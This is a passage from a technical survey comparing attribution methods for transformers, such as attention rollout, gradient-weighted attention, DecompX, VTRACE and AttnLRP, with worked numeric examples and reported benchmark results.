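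$$\bar A = \operatorname{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_h \odot A_h)^+\big]$$

For a vision transformer, both methods then multiply the tables $I + \bar A$ through the layers, much as rollout does.

The first paper prints the plus sign outside the mean, so it is unclear whether clipping comes before or after averaging. The second paper says that both methods remove negative contributions before averaging, and it restates the first formula with the clipping inside the mean.

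The order matters when two heads in a layer disagree. In this example, the two middle columns give each head's gradient times its attention.

| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Clip, then average | Average, then clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sand | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The sand lowers the class score overall, but clipping before combining the heads makes it appear more important than the ear, while clipping afterwards gives it no credit. Chefer and colleagues' methods therefore discard opposing evidence before it can cancel supporting evidence, the same problem that Chefer and colleagues had found in rollout. With one head per layer, the two orders would give the same result.

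Before clipping, though, the products contain more information than the attention weights. The gradient with respect to $a_h(i,j)$ is the dot product of $x_j W_V^h W_O^h$ with the direction that most increases the class score at position $i$. Multiplying this gradient by the attention weight gives the score of the head contribution $c_h(i,j)$, as in the earlier example with patches A and B, except that the direction now also reflects later layers. The second method therefore takes the values into account, at least for small changes.

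Multiplying the tables across layers introduces a different error, because the gradient in an early layer already includes the effect of all later layers. Suppose one patch reaches the CLS position in a single attention step with an entry of 0.3, and another needs two steps with entries of 0.5 each. Multiplying gives the first patch 0.3 and the second 0.25. Doubling all the model's class scores would not change its ranking of the classes, but it would double every gradient. The patches would then get 0.6 and 1.0, so the second would rank above the first.

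Chefer and colleagues tested both methods on ViT-Base with the ImageNet validation images. They removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels in order of score and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve, in percent. The results below are for maps that explain the predicted class.

| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
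| Last layer's attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| First method, with relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Second method, with attention | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The two methods performed almost equally, and Chefer and colleagues concluded that the relevance values were unnecessary. Both beat rollout, but much of the gain did not require combining layers. When Chefer and colleagues applied the first method to the last layer alone, it scored 18.01 and 52.43. Wu and colleagues similarly found that adding gradients in the last layer improved faithfulness more than combining attention across layers did.

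The second method also works for models where one sequence attends to another, such as a question attending to an image. Chefer and colleagues applied it to DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects, and used the maps to outline them. Average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for their first method and 0.1 for rollout. These were the best results at the time, although outlining objects does not test faithfulness.

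### One weight for each head

GMAR, by Jo and colleagues, uses gradients more coarsely. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the attention weights. For each head, it then adds up the absolute values of the gradients (the L1 version) or takes the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 version). It divides these totals by their sum to get head weights that add up to 1, multiplies each head's map by its weight, and combines the layers much as rollout does. Neither version keeps the sign of the gradients, so a head that strongly lowers the "beagle" score can get as much weight as one that raises it.

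The published algorithm computes one weight for each head number and reuses those weights in every layer. ViT-Large, the model used in the experiments, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so 16 weights would cover 384 heads. But heads are numbered arbitrarily in each layer. Suppose a model has two layers of two heads, and the gradients add up to 3 for head 1 and 1 for head 2 in the first layer, and to 1 and 3 in the second. Adding by head number gives 4 and 4, so each head gets a weight of 0.5, the same equal weighting as in rollout.

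Swapping the two heads of the second layer, along with their matrices, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but the totals become 6 and 2, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the map changes. Computing separate weights for each layer would avoid this, because the head with the larger gradients would get a weight of 0.75 in either order.

The algorithm also handles the residual stream differently from rollout. It multiplies the running product $T$ by the new layer's weighted map, then adds a multiple of the identity matrix, $T \leftarrow T A + \alpha I$. For two layers with $\alpha = 1$, this gives $I + A_2 + A_1A_2$, while $(I + A_1)(I + A_2)$ also contains $A_1$. The missing $A_1$ term represents information that moved between positions in the first layer and then bypassed the second. Jo and colleagues' code might differ from the printed algorithm on either point.

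They fine-tuned ViT-Large on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, and reported four of the standard measures.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 10.09 | 10.75 | 22.61 | 65.8 |
| Rollout | 12.17 | 11.97 | 25.78 | 46.2 |
| GMAR, L1 | 10.62 | 12.15 | 23.93 | 56.1 |
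| GMAR, L2 | 10.64 | 12.16 | 22.13 | 55.9 |

GMAR beat rollout on every measure, but by only 0.18 or 0.19 on insertion, and Grad-CAM did better on deletion and average increase. The table has no random scores for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much these differences matter. It also leaves out both methods of Chefer and colleagues, who had used gradients to weight heads four years earlier.

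*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) presents GradSkip, a method that computes separate head weights in every layer from two scores. The first score is how much attention a head gives to positions whose vectors have large gradients. GradSkip sets this score to zero for any head that falls below a quarter of the layer's highest. The second is how concentrated the head's attention is, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. GradSkip scales each set of scores to sum to 1 within the layer and averages the two.

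Suppose three heads have gradient numbers of 4, 2 and 0.5 and Gini coefficients of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The third head's gradient number is below the threshold of 1, so the gradient shares are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The Gini shares are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, and the final weights are 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15. The third head keeps some influence only because its attention is concentrated.

GradSkip adds up the weighted maps, multiplies each column by the length of the vector at that position and rescales the rows to sum to 1. It then passes scores backwards through the layers, splitting them at each layer between attention and the bypass. The split depends on the image, whereas rollout always splits scores evenly. Buratti and colleagues intend a layer that changes little to send nearly all of its scores through the bypass. But their formula compares the size of a layer's output with the size of its input,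 each weighted by the gradient, so if the output includes the residual stream, a layer that changes nothing gets an even split.

On 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-Base, GradSkip scored 0.45 on insertion minus deletion, with removed pixels filled with the mean colour. MUTEX and TIS, which mask parts of the image many times, scored 0.43 and 0.42, and the first method of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.29. GradSkip needed about 69 billion arithmetic operations per map, compared with 378 billion for Chefer and colleagues' method, 1,003 billion for MUTEX and 17,809 billion for TIS.

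The head weights appear to matter a great deal. GradSkip's score fell to 0.35 with only the gradient numbers and to 0.33 with only the Gini coefficients. In a separate test, keeping only the quarter of heads with the highest Gini coefficients raised the score by an average of 0.26 over using all heads, though the gain varied widely. But Buratti and colleagues tuned the threshold and the balance between the two numbers with the same measures on ImageNet validation images. This may make GradSkip look better than it would on new data, although they tuned the competing methods too.

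Concentrated attention isn't always meaningful, either. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's heads often concentrate on separator tokens whose values are close to zero, and such a head would get credit for its high Gini coefficient.

GradSkip is also limited because it uses only the patch positions and discards the CLS token. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that this may lose useful information in models that classify from the CLS token. In these models, only the CLS vector affects the prediction after the last layer, so the gradients at the patch positions there are zero, as Chefer and colleagues had noted when adapting Grad-CAM. GradSkip's starting scores depend on those gradients, so an implementation would have to start from an earlier point in the network.

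### Learning the weights from masking experiments

Gradients and concentration are both guesses about which heads matter. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead fit the weights to the measured effects of removing tokens. Their method, AT2, gives each head in each layer of a language model one learned coefficient $\theta_{lh}$, which may be negative. The score of a token, or of a longer piece of the prompt, is

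$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, \text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to $s$ while the model writes the sentence to be explained, averaged over the tokens of that sentence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from 2,000 examples. They run the model 32 times on each example, each time removing each token with a probability of one half. To remove a token, they block attention to it in all layers. They record the probability of the original sentence in each run, then choose the coefficients that make the total score of the remaining tokens correlate best with the log-odds of that probability. This takes 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new example then takes less than half the time of a single run.

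The reference method fits a new linear model to each example, using 32 to 256 masked runs. AT2 performed about as well as this method did with many runs, and it consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention performed poorly. In one example, where the model had stated the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, AT2 gave high scores to related words in the match report, whereas averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

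AT2 learns to predict the full effect of removing a token, including changes in where other heads attend, because the model recomputes its attention after each masking. Rollout and GMAR are not trained to predict this effect. But the test used the same kind of intervention as AT2's training, which gave AT2 an advantage over methods that were not fitted to any intervention.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason in text about an image. Its method, vStream, uses a separate vision model to group the image into regions, then learns one weight per head from masking those regions. It can score the regions after each reasoning step, while the model is still writing.

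In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, vStream's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, compared with 0.40 for averaged attention. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, reached 0.71 but took about 100 times as long. Random scores would be expected to average zero but reached 0.31, so part of every method's correlation must come from something other than accurate scoring, perhaps the different sizes of the regions.

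vStream's weights were less transferable than AT2's. Weights learned on mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for weights learned on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks removed this gap. vStream also scores positions in the language model, after a vision encoder may already have mixed information between patches, so a high-scoring region need not be where the evidence came from.

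The weights can also be learned from human judgements. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict which words people would mark as justifying a label, based on attention to and from the CLS token in BERT's last layer. On a held-out hate speech task, it agreed with human annotators better than 13 other methods did, with an F1 score (which balances missed words against wrongly marked ones) of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of the others. Mihaila prefers agreement with people to deletion tests because deleting words produces unnatural text, but such agreement doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

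### What a weight per head leaves out

Weighting the heads can correct one of rollout's errors. In the earlier two-layer example, one head copied a token into a part of the vector that the next layer never used. The gradient for that head is zero, so a gradient-based weight calculated within that layer removes the head from the map. This improves on treating all heads equally and probably explains much of the gain over rollout.

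Giving each head a single weight still can't correct errors within a head. In the earlier example of two heads and two patches, patch B contributed 1.50 to the "beagle" score and patch A contributed 0.03, a ratio of 50 to 1. GMAR and GradSkip use weights that are zero or positive, so B's score in the combined map can be at most 7/3 of A's. That maximum is the ratio of their attention weights in head 2, and reaching it requires ignoring head 1.

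AT2 allows negative coefficients, which can do better on one input. Coefficients of about −0.715 for head 1 and 2.245 for head 2 give exactly 0.03 and 1.50. But the same coefficients have to work for every input. If B's value in head 2 were −2.0 instead of 2.0, B would contribute −1.30, but its score would still be 1.50 because the attention weights would be the same. Learned coefficients can therefore capture a head's usual behavior but not what it does with a particular token.

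The methods of Chefer and colleagues avoid this limit because they compute a gradient for every attention weight rather than one number per head. However, they then set negative entries to zero, so those entries can no longer cancel positive ones.

Kang and colleagues also tried replacing their linear formula with deeper networks that took the same attention weights as input, but these were no more accurate. This may be because much of the remaining error comes from differences in the value vectors, which attention weights don't record.

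## Does following each head's values forward give clearer attribution?

A method can compute the heads' contributions as vectors, add them for each token, and only then convert each sum to a score, instead of combining attention weights.

### The length of a contribution

Kobayashi and colleagues score position $j$ by the length (the Euclidean norm) of the vector that it adds at position $i$. In a layer with several heads, they add the heads' contributions first:

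$$\text{score}(i,j) = \Big\|\sum_h c_h(i,j)\Big\|$$

The order matters when heads disagree. In this example, patch A's contributions through two heads are exact opposites, while patch B's are the same.

| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Add the lengths | Add the vectors, then take the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 10 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Patch A changes nothing at position $i$, but adding the lengths would still make it look five times as important as B. Adding the vectors first and then taking the length correctly gives A a score of zero.

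Kobayashi and colleagues tried this score on a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word that the model read in with the German word that scored highest, and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, attention weights had an error rate of 29.8 and the lengths had 25.0. Two older word-alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0, respectively. The results suggest that using the values removes some of the noise in attention maps, although a score can find the right translation without being faithful to the model.

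The score measures a vector's length and doesn't depend on its direction, so it is the same for every class. It also misses cancellation between tokens. If token A adds (3, 4) and token B adds (−3, −4), both score 5 although together they change nothing.

A year later, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* extended the split to the residual stream and layer normalisation. With layer normalisation's divisor held fixed, the parts add up exactly to the block's output, apart from the learned shift. The paper used this split to estimate how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. It divided the length of the other positions' combined contribution by the sum of that length and the length of the position's own contribution. The averages for BERT-Base are below.

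| What the estimate includes | From other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and an equal bypass, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Head contributions | 85.2% |
| Head contributions and residual stream | 22.3% |
| Head contributions, residual stream and normalisation | 18.8% |

By this measure, rollout's even split greatly exaggerates how much one layer of BERT mixes its tokens. The amount of mixing also varies by position, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent, so no fixed split would be right. The analysis leaves out the MLPs. BERT also normalises after adding the attention output, whereas vision transformers typically normalise before the block, so their percentages may be quite different.

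### Scoring each layer and multiplying

ALTI (Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) combines such contributions across layers. As Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues describe it in *DecompX* (2023), ALTI splits the output of each attention block into one vector per position and measures how far each vector is from the whole output, using the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between entries). A smaller distance means a higher score. If the output is (4, 2), and position A contributes (5, 1) and position B contributes (−1, 1), then A is at a distance of 2 and B at a distance of 6, so A scores higher. ALTI then multiplies the layers' score tables together, as rollout does.

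This method uses the values within each layer but discards them between layers. In the earlier example of two heads writing to one position, the output at the middle position was (4, 6), with (4, 0) from token A and (0, 6) from token B. B gets the higher score because its vector is closer to the output, and multiplying the scores across layers carries this ranking to the CLS position. But the next head used only the first entry, which came entirely from A.

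### Carrying a vector for every token

DecompX avoids this error by keeping a separate vector for each input token at every position, which implements the accounts described earlier.

The difficulty is the MLP. For each neuron, DecompX multiplies every token's share of the input by the ratio of output to input, one of the three rules compared earlier. The credits always add up to the output, but they can fail to show that a token switched a neuron off. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If token A supplies 10 and token B supplies −11, the output is 0, so the ratio is 0 and both tokens get zero credit, even though the output would have been 10 without B.

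Biases belong to no token, so DecompX divides each bias vector among the accounts in proportion to the absolute value of their dot product with it. It then passes the accounts at the CLS position through the classifier, handling any nonlinear step as it handles the MLP. This gives each token a positive or negative number for every class, and the numbers for a class add up to that class's score.

Modarressi and colleagues tested this on versions of BERT-Base trained for four text tasks. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's mask token, which appeared in its pre-training inputs, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average fall across all the fractions of tokens masked, so higher is better. GlobEnc, a predecessor of DecompX, combines lengths with rollout, and integrated gradients is a widely used gradient method.

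| Method | Film reviews | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Questions (QNLI) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc with MLPs added | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The full method outperforms the others by a wide margin on all four tasks. On film reviews, the model lost 2.64 points of accuracy when it kept only the 10 percent of tokens the method ranked highest, compared with 7.34 points for the next-best method that follows vectors.

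In the fourth row, however, DecompX stops before the classifier and scores each token by the length of its final vector, so its scores no longer depend on the class. This version beats GlobEnc on three of the four tasks but ALTI on only two. Carrying vectors through the layers therefore seems to help, but much of the advantage comes from measuring them in the direction of the predicted class, which ALTI and GlobEnc never do. Leaving out the MLPs lowered the result from 0.627 to 0.494 on film reviews, but only from 0.453 to 0.452 on questions.

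Tracking contributions this way takes a lot of memory. In ViT-Base, storing a separate vector for each of the 197 input tokens at each of the 197 positions takes about 30 million numbers per layer, compared with about 150,000 for the model itself.

### Values in vision transformers

*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduces TokenTM, a method for vision transformers. TokenTM adds two measurements of the values to the second method of Chefer and colleagues, which multiplies attention weights by gradients. It doesn't carry vectors through the network.

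For each head, TokenTM compares the vector at each position before and after the value and output matrices transform it. It calculates the ratio of the new length to the old, and uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors to measure how closely their directions agree. A softmax over all tokens then turns the cosines into shares. With only two tokens, cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 become shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first token's vector shrinks to half its length and the second keeps its length, their weights are 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37 and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27. TokenTM multiplies the attention weights by these token weights and by the positive part of the gradient, averages over the heads, and multiplies the results through the layers. It treats an MLP as a head that attends only to its own position.

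Keeping the same direction does not obviously make a contribution important. A head that turns fur texture into evidence for "beagle" might write in an entirely new direction, and TokenTM would give it a lower score for doing so. TokenTM also scores each head before averaging, so two opposed contributions like those of patch A can't cancel.

In the usual removal tests on ImageNet with DeiT, a vision transformer, TokenTM barely improved on the method it extends. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 15.75, compared with 15.88 for the earlier method (lower is better). Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first gave 58.12, compared with 57.53 (higher is better). The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, where the area fell from 17.52 to 16.07 in the first test and rose from 52.14 to 54.78 in the second.

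Wu, Duan and colleagues also tested their method on ViT-Base by adding its parts one at a time. Combining gradients and attention across layers gave scores of 16.98 and 55.25, and adding both length and direction changed the scores to 16.18 and 55.42. The values helped a little, but the method achieved most of its performance without them.

In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested DecompX and related text methods on three vision transformers: EVA Large, a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches, and a ViT-Base that classifies bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They used 5,000 ImageNet images for the first two and 2,000 X-rays for the third. They measured deletion and insertion, omitting the tokens of removed patches entirely, and for the ImageNet models they also measured how well the maps outlined the object.

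The text methods did poorly in their original form. On ViT-Base, ALTI did worse than random scores because it sets negative values to zero in each layer, so multiplying the layer scores left almost all zeros. It was competitive on EVA Large. DecompX doesn't multiply layer scores, but its maps were noisy when it started from the first layer.

The remedy, SkipPLUS, runs DecompX several times from different starting layers. Each run treats the vectors entering its starting layer as the input and scores every position by what its vector contributes from that layer on. In a 12-layer model, SkipPLUS starts from each of layers 7 to 12 and adds up the six sets of scores. A variant called PLUS starts from all twelve layers.

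With SkipPLUS, DecompX outperformed every other method by a significant margin, except on insertion with EVA Large, where it was only competitive with the best. Insertion was a weak test here because random scores also did well on it, as these models can often recognise an image from randomly selected patches. Mehri and colleagues chose the middle layer after trying different cut-offs, so the choice may suit these models better than others.

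### Why would skipping the early layers help?

Mehri and colleagues describe the early layers as noisy but don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is that errors build up, because a run from the first layer replaces twelve MLPs with fixed ratios, compared with six for a run that starts at layer 7. A late start also takes the early layers' work as given. That includes their influence on the queries and keys at the starting layer, an influence that a run from the first layer would leave out.

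The drawback is that the scores belong to positions at layer 7 rather than to patches. If an early layer copied information about the sand to the ear position, SkipPLUS attributes it to the ear. This may do little harm in practice, because positions in vision transformers tend to resemble their own patches until late in the network.

The deletion test might not detect the mistake. Leaving out a token removes both the patch's pixels and its position, where the model might have stored information from other patches. If the model used the position of a blank patch of sky this way, SkipPLUS would give the patch a high score, and removing it would lower the model's confidence, even though the sky itself was not evidence for anything. Changing the pixels while keeping the position would separate the two effects.

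When TokenTM combined only the first three layers of ViT-Base, the area for removing the highest-scoring pixels first was 22.57. It fell to 19.24 with nine layers and 16.18 with all twelve, so the last three layers improved the map about as much as the six before them. This suggests that late layers are especially informative about the class, but it doesn't show that early layers do harm, because every version included them.

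### Evidence that passes through written words

A model that reasons in text can use an image indirectly. It might attend to an officer's cap, write the word "badge", and later base its answer on that word. A method that only follows information directly from the image to the answer would miss the cap's influence.

Ferrando and Voita's Information Flow Routes (2024) represents a prediction as a graph. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the graph's nodes are the vectors at each position and the model's components, and attribution follows the routes between them. This can give more detail than one score per token, but Yuan, Wang and colleagues object that the method measures only direct contributions from the input to the answer.

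VTRACE, a method published in September 2026, starts by subtracting the average value of all image tokens from each image token's value, and does the same for text tokens. This leaves what distinguishes each token from others of its kind. VTRACE then scores every pair of an earlier and a later token by adding up the earlier token's contributions over the heads and measuring how far the sum points in the direction of the attention block's whole update at the later token. It sets negative scores to zero and averages over the layers. Because it adds the heads before removing negative numbers, contributions from opposed heads can cancel.

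The scores form a table $W$, which VTRACE divides by its largest entry. It then adds up the routes of every length:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much weight longer routes get. With $\gamma = 1$, a patch that contributes 0.1 to the answer directly, and 0.5 to a word that contributes 0.4 to the answer, gets a score of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. In the example with the cap, direct attribution ranked the most relevant patch 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes raised it to 2nd.

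Averaging over layers before counting routes can create routes that the model couldn't have used. Suppose the patch affects the position of "badge" only in layer 20, and the answer uses that position only in layer 5. The patch's information arrives too late to reach the answer through that position, but VTRACE still multiplies the two scores. A token's final score also includes routes that only pass through it, so a patch can get credit for information that came from another patch.

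The last step puts the image and text scores on one scale. VTRACE masks all the image tokens, then all the text tokens of the prompt, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are 4, 6 and 8, the image's share is (4 + 8 − 6) / 2 = 3 and the text's is (6 + 8 − 4) / 2 = 5. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that the image and text totals are in the ratio 3 to 5.

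Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions. The results below are for one of these sets, MMStar, with the model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Method | Insertion, image only (higher is better) | Deletion, image only (lower is better) | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
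| Information Flow Routes | 0.539 | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

FlashTrace also follows evidence through written words, but only for a limited number of steps. VTRACE came first on all six sets, whether the model's answers were right or wrong. Counting indirect routes made the largest difference. Without them, the insertion score for image and text fell from 0.610 to 0.470, whereas leaving out the final rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. VTRACE is also fast, taking about 0.26 seconds for a whole response.

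The test doesn't quite measure the indirect influence that VTRACE is meant to trace. Yuan and colleagues keep the original response fixed and measure how likely its words remain as they remove parts of the input. If removing the cap would have led the model to write "scarf" instead of "badge", the test measures the drop in the likelihood of "badge" but still scores the answer as though the model had written "badge". Letting the model write a new response after each removal would test the whole chain of influence. The comparison also includes no random scores.

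### Zeroing values instead of splitting them

All of these methods split up an output using the attention weights from the original run. VTRACE's masking step lets attention change, but it only sets the balance between image and text. DecompX would therefore still credit the ear in the earlier example where the sand shifts the CLS query, and treating values better cannot correct this.

One alternative is to change the model's computation and measure the result. Value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets one token's value vectors to zero in one layer and recomputes that layer's output. Modarressi and colleagues describe the score as the cosine distance between the new output vectors and the original ones. This method avoids approximating the MLP. In the example where A supplied 10 to a neuron and B supplied −11, zeroing B's value would raise the neuron's output from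 0 to 10, revealing B's influence.

But zeroing a value doesn't change the keys or queries in that layer, so the attention weights stay the same. In the earlier example of two heads and two patches, zeroing patch A's value lowers the "beagle" score from 1.53 to 1.50. Adding up the contributions gives the same 0.03, but masking A raises the score by 1.47. Capturing more of the effect on attention would require rerunning the later layers with the changed vectors. Value zeroing instead measures each layer separately and combines the layers with rollout.

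The measurements also take time. Done directly, zeroing each of ViT-Base's 197 tokens in each of its 12 layers means recomputing 2,364 layers, about as much work as running the model 197 times. Continuing each computation to the final output would raise this to about 1,280 runs.

Modarressi and colleagues found that value zeroing performed poorly across a whole model when they tested it on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They concede that their setup differed from the original one, which might account for part of the result. They also criticise the original evaluation. It compared the scores with the effect of blanking out one word at a time, which underrates words that can substitute for each other. Value zeroing has the same weakness because it removes one token at a time.

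## Does passing relevance backwards from the output give clearer attribution?

Carrying a separate vector for every token takes a lot of memory, and most of the stored numbers are unnecessary if we want to explain only one score. Relevance propagation instead starts from that score and divides it among the numbers that the last layer received. It then divides each share among the numbers in the layer before, and continues until it reaches the tokens. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to score the pixels of an image. Voita and colleagues used it to compare heads and stopped at the encoder layer they were studying, but the procedure can continue to the input.

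### Dividing relevance in one linear layer

Each output of a linear layer is a sum of contributions from the inputs. Relevance propagation divides an output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to these contributions. In this example, later layers have already assigned a relevance of 8 to one output and 3 to the other.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Relevance received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of input 1 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
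| Contribution of input 2 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Value of the output | 4 | 6 | |
| Relevance of the output | 8 | 3 | |

Input 1 contributed 6 to an output of 4, so it gets 6/4 of that output's relevance of 8, which is 12. It also gets 2/6 of the other output's relevance of 3, which is 1. Input 2 gets −4 from the first output and 2 from the second, for a total of −2. The inputs receive 13 − 2 = 11 in total, which equals the outputs' 8 + 3. This is the conservation rule, and if it holds in every layer, the tokens' scores add up to the score being explained.

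With $z_{jk}$ for the contribution of input $j$ to output $k$, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_m z_{mk} + \varepsilon}\,R_k$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and absorbs a negligible amount of relevance. A bias also receives a share of the relevance, as if it were another input. An MLP neuron's nonlinear function has a single input, so all the neuron's relevance passes to that input unchanged. DecompX's ratio of output to input has the same effect.

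You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that, in a purely linear network, these scores equal the change in the output from removing each input in turn. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same scores. In a transformer, the three methods give different scores.

### Why gradients don't add up in a transformer

The sum of gradient times input over all inputs is the rate at which the output would grow if every input grew by the same percentage. In a linear layer without biases, raising all the inputs by 1 percent raises the output by 1 percent, so the sum equals the output. If a layer multiplies two numbers that both grow with the input, the output rises by about 2 percent and the sum is twice the output. Layer normalisation cancels any change of scale, so the output doesn't grow and the sum is almost exactly zero.

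An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and their values are 1 and 3. The head outputs 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. Its matching scores before the softmax are 0 and 1.1. If the queries and keys grow with the input, the gap between the scores widens and the second token gets more weight. Gradient times input therefore adds 0.41 through the second token's key and another 0.41 through the query, so the attributions total 3.32, although the head's output is 2.5.

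Ali and colleagues traced the failure to these two operations and calculated how much relevance layer normalisation loses. The share lost is the variance divided by the sum of the variance and a small constant in the layer's formula. With a variance of 1 and a constant of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance remains.

Their repair treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants, so the head in the example passes back 0.25 and 2.25. Every step except the MLPs is now linear. If the MLPs use the ratio rule, one backward pass gives the same token scores as carrying accounts forwards, apart from the treatment of biases. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied the relevance rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the MLPs.

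In 2022, Ali and colleagues reported the best results at the time on a wide range of transformers and datasets. Later comparisons show more clearly how much the repair helps and where it falls short.

### Sending relevance to queries and keys

Treating attention weights as constants means that no token gets credit for influencing where a head attends. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) tries to assign that credit. When an attention weight multiplies a value, it splits the relevance of the product equally between the weight and the value. The value's half goes to the token that supplied the value, while the weight's half goes back through the softmax to the matching scores and is then split equally between the query and the key.

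For the softmax, let $s_j$ be the matching score for token $j$, $a_j$ its attention weight and $R_j$ the relevance that the weight received. The matching score gets

$$s_j\Big(R_j - a_j \sum_m R_m\Big)$$

In the example, the two weights receive relevance of 0.125 and 1.125. The first matching score is 0, so it receives none. The second receives 1.1 × (1.125 − 0.75 × 1.25), or about 0.21, which the key and the query share. The table compares how the three methods divide the head's output of 2.5.

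| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Position with the query | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.25 | 2.66 | 0.41 | −0.82 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.13 | 1.23 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

AttnLRP assigns the remaining 1.04 to a bias inside the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this bias is appropriate because a softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any matching score. They also found that most earlier rules, which forced the softmax to conserve relevance, could become numerically unstable. For normalisation, they derived the same rule Ali and colleagues had proposed.

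The relevance passed to the query can reach tokens missed by methods that treat attention weights as constant. In the earlier example, sand shifted the CLS query towards the ear, so some relevance can travel back through the query to the sand.

Neither this method nor that of Ali and colleagues needs to average over heads. The output matrix is a linear layer, so the ordinary rule assigns relevance to each head's 64 numbers. Both methods then pass each head's relevance back through that head's own weights and values, and add the results at the layer's input. If a patch supports "beagle" through one head and opposes it through another, the positive and negative relevance cancel. Rollout and the methods of Chefer and colleagues lose this cancellation when they combine attention maps.

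### Most of the gain in vision transformers comes from another rule

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by removing tokens in both orders and measuring the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. They used ViT-Base on ImageNet, and the language model Llama 2 7B on film reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles.

| Method | ViT-Base | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
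|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Second method of Chefer and colleagues | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention weights, γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The repair by Ali and colleagues greatly improves on gradient times input in every column. AttnLRP does better still, but in the vision transformer nearly all of its advantage comes from the γ-rule, which changes how linear layers divide relevance and is unrelated to attention.

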